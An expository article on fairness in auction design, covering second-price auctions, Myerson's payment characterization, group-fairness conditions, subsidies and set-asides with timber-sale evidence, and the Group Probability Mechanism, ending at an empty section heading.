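# Group Fairness and Individual Fairness in Auctions and Other Allocation Mechanisms

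## Background: auctions, chances and expected benefit

An auction is a procedure for selling an item in which the bids determine who receives it and how much each bidder pays. Economists study auctions within mechanism design, the part of economic theory concerned with rules that still work when participants hold private information and act in their own interest. Most of that work has focused on efficiency, meaning that the item goes to whoever values it most, and on revenue for the seller. *Equitable Auctions* (Finster, Loiseau and colleagues, 2024) observes that the division of gains among bidders has had much less attention.

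The division matters most when people need the item to live or work. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Efficiency with Equality*, point to car-licence auctions in several large Asian cities, where high prices keep lower-income residents from owning a car, and to housing auctions, where richer buyers take the homes most likely to gain in value. Roughly, group fairness requires that groups of bidders, sorted by income or gender for instance, can expect similar total benefits from the auction, and individual fairness requires that individual bidders can expect similar benefits. A rule can equalise the group totals exactly even when all but one member of each group can expect nothing. Seeing how requires a precise definition of expected benefit.

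### What the bidders and the seller gain

Suppose a seller has one indivisible item and several people want it. Each has a valuation, the most that person would pay. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives two reasons why others may not know a bidder's valuation. The bidder's tastes are private, and the bidder may know something about the item's quality, such as whether a painting is an old master or a copy. From here on, we assume the simpler case in which only tastes are private, so learning someone else's valuation gives nobody a reason to revise their own.

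A bid is the valuation a bidder reports, which may not be their true one. The auction's rule, or mechanism, uses the bids to determine a winner and a set of payments. The winner's utility is their valuation minus their payment, and a loser who pays nothing has a utility of zero. Revenue is the sum of all payments. The seller has no use for the item, so revenue is also the seller's utility.

Social welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, including the seller's. Payments cancel out because the seller receives every dollar the bidders pay, so social welfare equals the winner's valuation. Once the winner is fixed, the price affects only how the winner and the seller split that welfare.

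### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A random draw breaks ties. Second-price auctions are also called Vickrey auctions, after William Vickrey.

The same six bidders serve as an example throughout. Group A's three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 4, and group B's three value it at 5, 4 and 2. If all six bid their valuations, A's top bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while the other five gain 0. Social welfare is 10, of which the seller receives 8. Group B's share of that welfare is the sum of its members' valuations times their chances of winning, which is zero here.

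No bidder would do better with a different bid. A's top bidder could bid 9 or 50 and would still pay 8, since the price comes from someone else's bid. With a bid of 7, that bidder would lose the item and the gain of 2. The bidder who values the item at 8 could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to them.

Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) give the general argument for bidding truthfully. If the highest competing bid is below a bidder's valuation, winning is profitable, and a truthful bid wins at a price equal to that competing bid. If the highest competing bid is above the valuation, winning would mean a loss, which a truthful bid avoids. A truthful bid therefore does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the competitors do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

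In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so a truthful bid never earns anything. Each bidder therefore bids below their valuation and has to guess how far below. Hartline (2016), in a textbook manuscript on mechanism design, solves the simplest case. Two bidders each have a valuation drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1, and each knows this about the other. If the rival bids half of the rival's valuation, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with valuation v expects (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore an equilibrium, because neither bidder gains by departing from it alone. Unlike truthful bidding in the second-price auction, this equilibrium depends on each bidder's beliefs about the other.

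A rule is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by bidding anything but their true valuation. It is individually rational if a truthful bidder never expects to lose by taking part. The second-price auction has both properties.

### When the rule is partly a lottery

A seller may also use a randomised rule, in which the bids determine each bidder's probability of winning and a draw then picks the winner. A bidder's expected value is the valuation times the probability of winning. Subtracting the expected payment gives the expected utility, which measures the bidder's prospects. For example, a person who values the item at 4 and has an even chance of getting it at a price of 4 has an expected value of 2 but an expected utility of 0. The theory assumes that bidders are risk neutral, so an even chance of gaining 4 counts the same as a certain gain of 2.

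Randomised rules can be truthful too, and *Optimal Auction Design* contains the standard test for it. Hold the other bids fixed. Let x(b) be a bidder's chance of winning with a bid of b, let p(b) be the expected payment, and let v be the valuation, with 0 as the lowest valuation possible. The rule is incentive compatible exactly when two conditions hold:

- The chance x(b) never falls as b rises.
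- The payment follows from the chance: p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz − c, where c does not depend on the bidder's own bid.

Subtracting this payment from v·x(v) gives the expected utility of a truthful bidder:

U(v) = c + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz

A bidder's expected utility is the area under the winning-chance curve from 0 up to their valuation, plus a constant. The constant is the utility of a bidder with valuation 0, which is normally zero in a rule where only the winner pays.

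The proof compares two possible valuations, a lower one s and a higher one t. The bidder with valuation t must not gain by posing as s, and the bidder with valuation s must not gain by posing as t. Written out and rearranged, the two requirements become

s·[x(t) − x(s)] ≤ p(t) − p(s) ≤ t·[x(t) − x(s)]

Since t is larger than s, the outer terms can be in that order only if x(t) is at least x(s), which is the first condition. As s and t approach each other, the bounds converge, so the price of each small increase in chance must equal the bid at which that increase becomes available. Adding up these prices for bids from 0 to v gives the payment formula.

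Suppose a bidder has no chance of winning with a bid below 2, a chance of 1/4 with a bid from 2 up to 6, and a chance of 3/4 with a bid of 6 or more. A graph of the chance of winning against the bid is a staircase with two steps. A bidder with a valuation of 8 wins with probability 3/4, for an expected value of 6, which is the area of a rectangle 8 wide and 3/4 high. The part of the rectangle under the staircase consists of a block 4 wide and 1/4 high and a block 2 wide and 3/4 high. Their areas are 1 and 1.5, so the expected utility is 2.5. The rest of the rectangle, above the staircase, has an area of 3.5, which is the expected payment.

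The payment of 3.5 consists of 0.5 for a quarter chance of winning at a price of 2 and 3 for an additional half chance at a price of 6. If the bidder bid 4 instead, they would buy only the quarter chance and give up the half chance, even though its price is below their valuation. Their expected utility would drop from 2.5 to 1.5. A bidder with a valuation of 3 who bids truthfully buys only the quarter chance and has an expected utility of 0.25. Bidding 7 would add the half chance at a price of 6 and result in an expected loss of 1.25.

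The seller need not charge losers. Charging only the winner 3.5 ÷ 3/4, or about 4.67, brings in the same amount on average, and since that price is less than 8, the winner never regrets having bid. Jia and colleagues use this form of payment in their proposed lottery.

The same relationship holds in the second-price auction. A's top bidder faces a best rival bid of 8, so the chance of winning is 0 for bids below 8 and 1 for bids above it. The area under that curve between 0 and 10 is 2, which is the bidder's gain, and the remaining 8 is the price.

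Under this formula, a truthful bidder's benefit comes from the chances the rule would have given to lower bids. If a bidder with a valuation of 4 could not have won with any bid under 4, then winning at 4 brings no benefit, however likely the win. A designer can therefore help such a bidder only by giving bids under 4 a chance of winning, or by using the constant c to pay the bidder an amount that does not depend on their own bid (though it may depend on the bids of others).

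Jia and colleagues state the payment formula without a constant and present it as the only one compatible with truthfulness and voluntary participation, which is slightly too strong. If a seller gave every bidder an extra dollar regardless of the bids, bidders would have the same reasons to bid truthfully, and nobody would be discouraged from taking part. *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (Brown University, 2025) keeps the constant, and voluntary participation requires only that it not be negative.

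### What the expectation averages over

A bidder's expected utility is an average over whatever is still uncertain, so it depends on when it is calculated. Hartline distinguishes three stages. Ex ante, bidders know only the probability distribution from which valuations are drawn. At the interim stage, each bidder knows their own valuation but still treats the others' as random. Ex post, everyone has acted and the outcome is known. The choice of stage can change how a rule is judged. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which people's welfare is evaluated and in whether incentives are taken into account.

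The second-price auction with six bidders shows how large the difference can be. Suppose everyone believes each valuation, in either group, is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. A bidder with valuation v then wins if the other five valuations are all below v, which has probability (v/10)⁵. The area under that curve from 0 to v is v⁶/600,000.

| Bidder | Utility with all six valuations fixed | Interim chance of winning | Interim expected utility |
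|---|---|---|---|
| A, valuation 10 | 2 | 100% | 1.67 |
| A, valuation 8 | 0 | 32.8% | 0.44 |
| A, valuation 4 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.007 |
| B, valuation 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 0.026 |
| B, valuation 4 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.007 |
| B, valuation 2 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |

At the interim stage, no bidder has an expected utility of zero. Even the bidder with a valuation of 2 could be facing five people who value the item less, as far as that bidder knows. Different beliefs about the two groups would change the figures, but none would be zero as long as each bidder thought it possible to outbid all the others. At the ex ante stage, the inequality disappears because all six people have the same prospects, and each expects a utility of about 0.24. Once the actual valuations are known, five of the six have a utility of zero.

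It is natural to ask at the interim stage whether people will take part and bid honestly, since that is when they decide. The truthfulness test applies there too, with x now standing for the chance of winning averaged over the others' valuations. It follows that the chances of winning, together with each bidder's utility at the lowest valuation, determine the seller's expected revenue, whatever the details of the payments. Myerson calls this the revenue-equivalence theorem. The same two things determine each bidder's interim expected utility. Payments can still change how the gains are divided once the auction is over. Finster and colleagues show that in sales of several identical items, each bidder's interim expected utility is the same whether winners pay their own bids or one common price, but the two rules divide the realised gains among the winners differently. With a single item and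 no payments to or from losers, everyone except the winner ends with zero utility at any price.

The most important stage for lotteries falls between the interim and ex post stages, when the valuations are fixed but the rule has not yet made its random draw. Suppose the seller rolls a die to give the item to one of the six bidders. Before the roll, A's top bidder has an expected utility of 10/6, about 1.67, and B's lowest bidder has 2/6, about 0.33. After the roll, one bidder has the item and the other five have nothing, although the valuations have not changed.

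From here on, unless the text names another stage, expected benefit means expected utility with every valuation fixed and the average taken only over the rule's random draws. This definition requires no assumption about what bidders believe about one another. It also matches the setup used by Jia and colleagues, whose group-fairness condition must hold for every possible list of valuations. They remark that most bidders have an expected utility of 0 when each group's item goes to its highest bidder, which would be false if expected utility were measured at the interim stage. The definition is harsh, however, because it treats a bidder who was narrowly outbid as having had no chance of benefiting.

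## What a group guarantee promises

In a second-price auction among the six bidders of the running example, group B wins nothing, because its highest valuation is 5 and group A's is 10. Few people would object if the item were a painting, but governments often do when it is a home, a licence or a public contract, and they add a condition on how the groups must fare. *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2024) lists as examples affordable-housing quotas in the United Kingdom, US targets for buying from small firms, and efforts by the US telecoms regulator to help small and regional companies.

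The case for such a condition depends on what a bid measures. As Fallah and colleagues point out, a low-income household that needs shelter may bid less for a home than a wealthy buyer who plans to resell it. Bids then reflect wealth as much as need, and the same is true of bids for a car licence. The case is harder to make for public contracts and resource sales, where a firm may bid less simply because it would do less with the item. Favouring that firm would then waste some of the item's value.

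In the United States, the legal basis for a preference depends on which group it favours. Preferences by firm size rest on statute. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) cites the Small Business Act's goal of awarding small businesses at least 23 percent of the value of federal prime contracts, which then totalled roughly $500 billion a year. Preferences by race are much less secure because, since *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), courts have upheld federal racial classifications only when they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An executive order from President Biden aimed to direct 15 percent of procurement dollars to small businesses owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people by fiscal year 2025. *Equitable Auction Design with Provable Regret Guarantees* (Wang, Koçyiğit and Rujeerapaiboon, 2025) describes this as a former target.

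### Why envy-freeness falls short

Economists have a standard notion of fairness for dividing things up. A rule is envy-free if no bidder would rather have another bidder's outcome and payment than their own. The second-price auction is envy-free. A's top bidder gets the item for 8, and nobody else wants it at that price, since the runner-up would gain nothing and B's best bidder would lose 3. Even if the seller raised the price to 9.99, there would still be no envy. Jia and colleagues reject envy-freeness as a group guarantee because a price too high for every poorer bidder also removes any wish to trade places with the winner.

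With a single item, envy-freeness requires this outcome rather than just permitting it, because the item must go to a bidder with the highest valuation. Suppose a winner with valuation v pays p, and a loser with valuation w pays q, which is usually zero. The winner does not envy the loser if v − p ≥ −q, and the loser does not envy the winner if −q ≥ w − p. Together these give v ≥ w, whatever the payments. Any rule that sometimes lets B's best bidder win over A's therefore creates envy in A. The same two inequalities, written for chances of winning, show that a bidder in an envy-free lottery never has a smaller chance than someone who values the item less.

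*Fair Equilibria in Sponsored Search Auctions*, by Birmpas, Celli and colleagues, instead applies the test to whole groups and leaves out prices. It considers advertisers competing for slots on a web page, where a platform may want small companies to remain visible next to large ones. One group envies another if it would get more total value from the other group's slots than from its own. With one indivisible item, the losing group always envies the winning group, so the paper uses a weaker condition, envy-freeness "up to one good", which disregards envy that would vanish if one item were removed from the other group's bundle. This condition puts some limits on how a platform can divide several slots. The platform can meet a scaled-down version by dealing out slots in turn, for instance two to the larger group for each one to the smaller. But any allocation of a single item satisfies the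 condition, because removing that item leaves nothing to envy.

### The main conditions

Jia and colleagues compare the groups' expected welfare, written SWₖ for group k. A rule satisfies ε-group fairness if

|SWₖ − SWₗ| ≤ ε

for every pair of groups and every possible list of valuations. In the running example, the second-price auction gives group A a welfare of 10 and group B a welfare of 0, so it passes only if ε is at least 10. Now let A's top bidder win with probability p and B's top bidder with probability 1 − p. The totals are 10p and 5(1 − p), which are equal at p = 1/3. Each group then has an expected welfare of 3.33, and social welfare falls from 10 to 6.67. Setting ε to 1 would allow p to rise to 0.4 and social welfare to 7. How a seller can run such a draw without giving bidders a reason to lie is a matter for the next section.

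Under this condition, the less a group's top bidder values the item, the more often the group wins. If B's top valuation were 1 instead of 5, B would have to win ten times out of eleven. The seller may want this if low bids reflect low incomes, but if they reflect a lack of interest, the item almost always goes to people who hardly want it.

Expected welfare ignores what people pay. Another guarantee equalises the groups' total expected utility, which subtracts payments. If the winner pays the second-highest bid in the winner's own group, A's top bidder gains 2 on winning and B's gains 1, so equal utility again requires p = 1/3. The two guarantees agree here only by coincidence. If A's second bidder had valued the item at 9, A's winner would gain only 1, and equal utility would require p = 1/2 while equal welfare still required 1/3. Birmpas and colleagues defend measuring fairness by value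 because, they argue, advertisers do not know what others paid and so judge fairness by who got which slots.

A third family of conditions ignores valuations and sets a minimum share for a group. Fallah and colleagues guarantee each group i a probability of winning of at least αᵢ. They prefer this to equal value because housing policy already counts homes, and because a minimum share does not treat a poorer group's lower bids as a measure of its benefit. *Auction Design with Fairness Concerns* (Pai and Vohra, 2012) uses the same condition for a single target group. In both papers, the probability is an average over bidders' possible valuations, so the seller may give group B no chance in one sale if B wins often enough in others.

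Wang and colleagues close that gap by requiring that, for every list of bids, the minority group's total chance of winning be at least γ times the majority's. A target share δ of all awards corresponds to γ = δ/(1 − δ), so the 15 percent procurement goal gives a γ of about 0.18.

The last two conditions come from the theory of dividing resources among agents. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study a planner who uses predictions to hand out scarce places, such as specialist appointments, free of charge. They treat each group as one agent whose utility is the average benefit per member. Max-min fairness maximises the lowest of these averages. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the averages, with each group weighted by its share of the population.

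In this auction, with expected value as the benefit, max-min fairness gives the same result as equal welfare because the two groups are the same size. Proportional fairness gives each group a probability of winning equal to its share of the population, regardless of what its members bid. This is because the logarithm of "valuation times chance" splits into two terms, and the valuation term does not depend on how the seller allocates the chances, so it does not affect the solution.

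| Condition applied to the six bidders | A's chance | B's chance | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second-price auction) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B's share at least one quarter of A's | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| Equal group welfare, or max-min fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 6.67 |

The difference between the last two rows grows when one group's valuations are very low. If B's top valuation were 0.1, max-min fairness would give B the item 99 times in 100, and social welfare would be about 0.2. Under proportional fairness, social welfare would be about 5. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a general version of this result for their own setting. With two equal-sized groups, proportional fairness preserves at least half of the benefit the planner could achieve without a fairness condition, apart from an allowance for prediction error, whereas max-min fairness can lose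 nearly all of it.

### Totals and averages

A condition can compare group totals or group averages. The choice makes no difference with three bidders on each side, but it matters a great deal when the groups differ in size. Two of the groups in the experiments of Jia and colleagues have 100 and 900 members. If both have the same total expected welfare, the average member of the small group has nine times as much as the average member of the large one.

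A group's total welfare is also a poor guide to how much its members keep after paying. In one of those experiments, valuations in the group of 100 are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and valuations in the group of 900 from 0 to 8. The top bidders will typically be near 9.9 and 8.0, so equal welfare requires the small group to win about 45 percent of the time, and each group's total is about 4.4. The top two valuations are only about 0.1 apart in the small group and about 0.009 apart in the large one. If winners pay the second-highest bid in their own group, the small group's total expected utility is about 0.04 and the large group's about 0.005. The groups have equal welfare, but the small group has about nine times the utility of the large one, and more than 99 percent of the welfare goes to the seller as revenue.

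Bachmat and Livni Navon argue against comparing totals. Dividing a group at random into two changes nothing about the people in it, so it should not change the result of a fairness condition. Requiring equal totals fails this test. Suppose the best bidders in all groups have similar valuations, so that equal welfare means equal chances of winning. The group of 900 wins half the time. If it is divided into nine groups of 100, the same people win nine times out of ten. Their version of proportional fairness removes this effect by weighting each group by its size.

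Minimum shares are easy to correct for group size in the same way. Wang and colleagues show that the seller can guarantee the minority an average chance at least γ′ times the majority's by setting γ in the original condition to γ′ times the ratio of minority to majority members. For a minority of 100 and a majority of 900, equal average chances require γ = 1/9, which gives the minority one tenth of the total. Pai and Vohra build a similar correction into their model by setting the target group's share equal to its proportion of the bidders.

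A group's average chance of winning doesn't show how the chances are spread among its members. A group of 100 in which one person wins with probability 0.1 and the others have no chance has the same average as a group in which everyone wins with probability 0.001.

### Subsidies and set-asides

Sellers mostly use subsidies and set-asides to meet a group target. A subsidy adds a credit to the favoured group's bids or, almost equivalently, lets its members pay only part of what they bid. A set-aside reserves some of the items for that group.

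With a credit of 4, group B's top bid counts as 9, still below A's 10. A's top bidder wins and pays 9, the lowest bid that would still have won, so the seller earns more than the original 8 and group B gains nothing. With a credit of 6, B's top bid counts as 11 and wins. Its bidder pays 4, again the lowest bid that would have won, and gains 1, while the seller's revenue falls by half. A set-aside for group B produces the same winner and price.

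The two instruments look alike in this single sale but differ over many sales. Pai and Vohra consider a seller who wants the item to go to the bidder with the highest valuation as far as possible, but must let the target group win with a given probability. They find that a set-aside is never optimal. If an ordinary second-price auction falls short of that probability, the best rule is a flat subsidy, under which the target group's highest bidder wins whenever their valuation is within a fixed amount λ of the highest overall.

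A flat subsidy shifts the sales in which the target group's best bidder trails by the least. Suppose that bidder trails by 1, 2 and 9 in three sales, and the group must win one of them. A credit between 1 and 2 shifts the first sale to the group and lowers social welfare by 1. If the seller has to reserve a sale for the group before seeing any bids, social welfare falls by 4 on average.

Fallah and colleagues reach a similar result for a seller who wants revenue. Their rule compares bidders by virtual value, which is the valuation minus a term for the gain that the seller must leave the bidder to keep bids truthful:

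φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that a bidder from the group values the item at v or less, and f is the corresponding density. Without a fairness condition, the item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and the seller keeps it if all virtual values are negative. With the condition, the seller adds a constant boost to one group's virtual values. If the boost is positive, that group wins with exactly its promised probability, since a larger boost than the promise requires would reduce revenue. If the groups' promised probabilities add up to more than the probability of a sale without the condition, the seller also lowers the minimum prices.

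When valuations in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a bidder with valuation v has a virtual value of 2v − 10. In a weaker group with valuations spread evenly from 0 to 5, the virtual value is 2v − 5. A seller who cares only about revenue would therefore let a bidder from the weaker group win with a valuation up to 2.5 below that of a group A rival. Favouring weaker bidders makes the strong ones pay more, so up to a point a preference for the weaker group also raises the seller's revenue.

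In a series of sales, a guarantee can also distort bidding. Fallah and colleagues describe bidders who might bid low today because a win by anyone in their group would reduce the group's chances later. The optimal rule offsets this by paying a bonus to every member of the winning group and charging all bidders an entry fee. The bonus compensates losing members for the future chances their group has given up. In large auctions, the entry fee roughly cancels out the bonus.

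Wang and colleagues, in contrast to Pai and Vohra, find that set-asides are optimal for a revenue-maximising seller who knows how valuations are distributed. The results are compatible because the guarantees differ. Pai and Vohra's target holds on average, so the seller can concentrate the favoured group's wins in the sales where they reduce revenue least. Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds for every list of bids, so the seller cannot make up for a shortfall in one sale with wins in another. In each sale, the seller must reserve a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the chance of winning for the minority's best bidder, and the rest goes to the best bidder overall. With γ = 1/4, as in the table above, the reserved share is one fifth.

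### When the target is investment

A government may want small firms to win contracts only so that they buy better equipment or train their staff and can one day compete without help. Pai and Vohra extend their model to bidders who can spend money before the auction to raise their likely valuation.

If the government cares only about how often the target group wins, a flat subsidy remains optimal. Under the price rule, each winner's gain equals what that winner adds to social welfare, so bidders have the right incentive to invest. If the government instead wants the target group to invest a given amount, the best subsidy depends on the bidder's valuation. It is zero for the lowest and highest possible valuations and positive in between.

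This follows from the area formula. Giving bidders with low valuations a chance of winning also benefits everyone with a higher valuation, so it rewards investment more than giving the same chance only to bidders with high valuations. A flat subsidy also raises the chances of strong bidders, but that increase has little effect on investment.

Such a subsidy would be hard to run in practice, so Pai and Vohra also compare simpler rules in a numerical example with one bidder from each group. Expected social welfare is 0.918 with a flat subsidy, 0.913 with a set-aside and 0.911 with a percentage subsidy. The flat subsidy achieves the highest welfare only by letting the target bidder win 92.7 percent of the time, against 86.1 percent under the set-aside. Pai and Vohra argue, though the example does not test it, that the set-aside would give higher welfare if the other bidder's investment also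 responded to the rule, since that bidder has less reason to invest when it wins so rarely.

### Evidence from timber auctions

The best evidence on the cost of these instruments comes from the US Forest Service's sales of the right to cut timber on public land. Athey and colleagues study its sales in California between 1982 and 1989, of which 163 were set-asides for firms with at most 500 employees and 1,167 were open to everyone. Using only the open sales, they estimate how much small and large firms valued the timber and what it cost them to take part. To check the model, they use it to predict the results of the set-asides. The predictions are within 5 percent of the actual number of bidders and within 2 percent of the actual price.

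According to the model, setting a sale aside reduced social welfare by about 17 percent and revenue by about 5 percent. The revenue loss was small because more small firms took part when they did not have to compete with large ones. Without these additional firms, revenue would have fallen by 30 percent and welfare by 28 percent.

Athey and colleagues then simulate a 6 percent subsidy in every sale, where a winning small firm pays its bid divided by 1.06. The next table gives averages over all 1,330 sales. Prices and welfare are in dollars per thousand board feet of timber, and profits are in thousands of dollars per sale.

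| Policy | Sales won by small firms | Price | Small firms' profit | Large firms' profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 53.2% | 98.3 | 59.2 | 213.3 | 119.3 |
| Actual set-asides | 59.6% | 97.7 | 72.8 | 188.5 | 116.6 |
| Set-asides chosen to minimise losses | 58.9% | 98.7 | 67.4 | 199.1 | 118.7 |
| 6% subsidy in all sales | 59.6% | 101.9 | 75.3 | 185.1 | 119.1 |

Small firms win as many sales under the subsidy as under the set-asides, and revenue is about 4 percent higher. Large firms lose a little, and welfare is barely lower than with no preference. The theory of flat subsidies predicts these results. The third row shows that a better choice of which sales to set aside would have avoided most of the set-asides' welfare loss, though small firms would have profited less than under the subsidy.

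The Forest Service did not offer subsidies in these sales, so the last row is only the model's prediction. The predicted gain in revenue also depends on large firms having a real advantage. Athey and colleagues cite two studies of preferences for small firms in California highway contracts, where large firms had little advantage. Both found that the preference raised the state's costs, one by 3.8 percent and the other by less than 1 percent.

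### Who wins inside the favoured group

All these rules give the item to the strongest bidder in whichever group wins it. Fallah and colleagues prove this for their optimal rule, and it is part of Pai and Vohra's rule. Under the rules of Wang and colleagues, only the highest bidder in each group can win. Even the slot-dealing scheme of Birmpas and colleagues ranks the advertisers within each group by their bids.

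A minimum share depends only on the sum of the group members' chances of winning. The seller can move any chance a weaker member has to the group's strongest member, which raises social welfare and leaves the sum unchanged. A seller who wants efficiency will always do this. Under equal welfare the incentive is even stronger, because the group then reaches its required total welfare with a smaller chance of winning.

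The guarantee therefore changes nothing for the other members of group B. The bidders with valuations of 4 and 2 lose to a fellow member who bids 5 and receives the same credit, so their expected utility is zero under a set-aside or a subsidy of any size.

Official targets also don't measure how contracts are divided within the group. The 23 percent goal counts the value of contracts that go to small businesses as a class, so a handful of eligible firms could meet it by themselves. The timber study likewise reports wins and profits for small firms as a whole, though the class included both small logging companies and some mills, and firms with up to 500 employees qualified. In the set-aside sales, an average of 4.5 small firms entered and one bought the timber. Athey and colleagues estimate the cost of entry at $15,754 for the median sale, which the losing firms also paid.

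## Drawing a group by lottery, then selling to its highest bidder

In the running example, equal group welfare requires group A to win the item one time in three and group B two times in three. The most direct way to arrange this is a group lottery with auction, in which the seller randomly draws one group with these chances and holds a second-price auction among its members. The difficulty is that bidders know the seller has to work out the groups' chances from their bids.

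### The simple lottery and how to cheat it

Suppose the seller collects sealed bids and sets each group's chance of being drawn in inverse proportion to its highest bid. With highest bids of 10 in group A and 5 in group B, A's chance is (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/5) = 1/3, and B's is 2/3. The winner pays the second-highest bid in the group drawn, which is 8 in A and 4 in B.

Both top bidders then have an expected utility of 2/3, the other four bidders have 0, and the seller's expected revenue is 5.33 instead of 8. The same method equalises expected welfare across any number of groups. If v is a group's top valuation, its chance of being drawn is proportional to 1/v, so the chance multiplied by v is the same for every group.

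These figures are based on truthful bids, but the top bidders have a reason to bid lower. If A's top bidder bids 9 instead of 10, A's chance rises from 1/3 to 5/14. The price on winning is still 8, so the bidder's expected utility rises from 0.67 to about 0.71. A bid just above 8 raises the chance to about 5/13 and the expected utility to about 0.77. B's top bidder can likewise gain by bidding just above 4.

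Jia and colleagues illustrate the problem with valuations of 9, 8 and 7 in one group and 7, 3 and 2 in the other. The second group's top bidder expects 4 × 9/16 = 2.25 from bidding 7 and 4 × 9/15 = 2.4 from bidding 6. (They print 35/15 for the second figure where their numbers give 36/15, which does not affect the point.)

If both top bidders in the running example shade their bids to just above their runners-up, the chances return to 1/3 and 2/3 and neither bidder gains. That happens only because the runners-up's valuations, 8 and 4, are in the same ratio as the top bidders' valuations, 10 and 5. If A's runner-up had a valuation of 9, the shaded bids would be about 9 and 4, and the chances 4/13 and 9/13. Group A would then have an expected welfare of 3.08 and group B 3.46, so the shading would also break the equality that the lottery was meant to produce.

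No change in the payments can make this rule truthful, because Myerson's test requires that a bidder's chance of winning never fall as the bid rises. Here the chance of A's top bidder jumps from 0 to 5/13 at a bid of 8, then declines to 1/3 at 10 and 1/5 at 20. Equal welfare requires giving the group with the lower top bid the higher chance, so a seller who computes the chances from the bids of potential winners always rewards those bidders for bidding less.

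### The Group Probability Mechanism

Jia and colleagues' Group Probability Mechanism avoids the problem by using only the bids of people who cannot win to compute each group's chance of being drawn.

1. The seller collects all the bids and then splits the bidders at random into a statistics half and an auction half.
2. Within the statistics half, the seller finds each group's highest bid, S₁ for group 1, S₂ for group 2 and so on. The seller then chooses group chances p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 and make p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … as large as possible, on the condition that no two of these products differ by more than ε.
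3. The seller draws one group with those chances.
4. The members of that group who are in the auction half compete in a second-price auction. Members of the statistics half cannot win and pay nothing.

The second step is a small linear programme. With two groups, where A has the higher bid in the statistics half, the solution is

p_A = (S_B + ε)/(S_A + S_B)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Setting ε to 0 brings back the inverse proportions of the simple lottery, and an ε as large as S_A gives A the item every time. With more groups and a small ε, the seller does best by giving an extra ε of welfare to every group whose top bid exceeds the harmonic mean of all the top bids, that is, the number of groups divided by the sum of 1/S over the groups.

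Suppose ε = 0 and the split puts A's bidder with a valuation of 8 and B's bidders with valuations of 5 and 2 in the statistics half. The top bids there are 8 and 5, so A's chance is 5/13 and B's is 8/13. The auction half contains A's other two bidders, with valuations of 10 and 4, and B's bidder with a valuation of 4. If the draw picks A, the top bidder wins at a price of 4 and gains 6. If it picks B, the only B member left wins and, without a minimum price, pays nothing. These two bidders' expected utilities are 2.31 and 2.46. B's strongest bidder cannot win because the split put that person in the statistics half.

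Splitting bidders in this way is an old technique. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues looked for a way to sell digital goods such as audio files, which a seller can copy without limit, at a good price without knowing the demand. They proved that an auction with no randomness is truthful exactly when each bidder's price does not depend on their own bid. One of their auctions therefore finds the best price for a random sample of bids and offers it to everyone else.

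*On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (2013) analyses a version in which each half's best price applies to the other half, so everyone has a chance to buy. When there is only one item, the bidders who supply the statistics cannot buy it, but they need not be half of the bidders. Vöcking's *Randomized Mechanism Design* describes a 2006 auction by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira that assigns only a small fraction of the bidders to a statistics set and most to a second-price auction.

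### Why truthful bidding is optimal

The Group Probability Mechanism is truthful for every outcome of the split and the group draw. A bidder in the statistics half neither wins nor pays, whatever the bid, so a truthful bid is as good as any other. A bidder in the auction half cannot affect the group chances, which depend only on the statistics half. The bid matters only if the seller draws the bidder's own group, and the bidder is then in an ordinary second-price auction, where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

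Myerson's formula gives the same result. If w is the highest bid among a bidder's rivals from the same group in the auction half, the bidder's chance of winning rises from 0 to p, the group's chance of being drawn, once their bid exceeds w. A bidder with a valuation v above w therefore has an expected utility of p(v − w).

A truthful bid is therefore optimal for every outcome of the split and draw, not just on average. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) calls this stronger property universal truthfulness, and defines a universally truthful mechanism as a random choice among deterministic rules that are each truthful. Under a rule that is truthful only in expectation, a bidder who learned the result of the draw in advance might have a reason to lie. Universal truthfulness also does not require bidders to be risk neutral. As Goldberg and colleagues note,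 for every amount, a truthful bid maximises the probability of gaining more than that amount.

The seller can make the argument easier for bidders to see by running the last step as an ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) proves that, in a similar three-way split, truthful bidding is then obviously dominant, meaning that the worst outcome of staying in until the price reaches one's valuation is at least as good as the best outcome of doing anything else.

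The proof covers only lies by a single bidder acting for their own gain. In the example above, suppose A's bidder with a valuation of 8, who is in the statistics half, bids 1 to help A's top bidder. Group A's chance rises from 5/13 to 5/6, and the top bidder's expected utility rises from 2.31 to 5. The helper gives up nothing. The same favour in an ordinary second-price auction would cost the seller money, but here it also lowers group B's chance. Goldberg and colleagues assume that bidders do not collude. The seller can discourage such favours by making the split only after all the bids are in, since a helper who bids 1 might then land in the auction half and lose a real chance of winning.

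Group membership must also be verifiable. If A's top bidder could pass as a member of B after the same split, that bidder would still face a rival bid of 4, but their chance of winning would rise from 5/13 to 8/13 and their expected utility from 2.31 to 3.69.

### Does the group guarantee hold?

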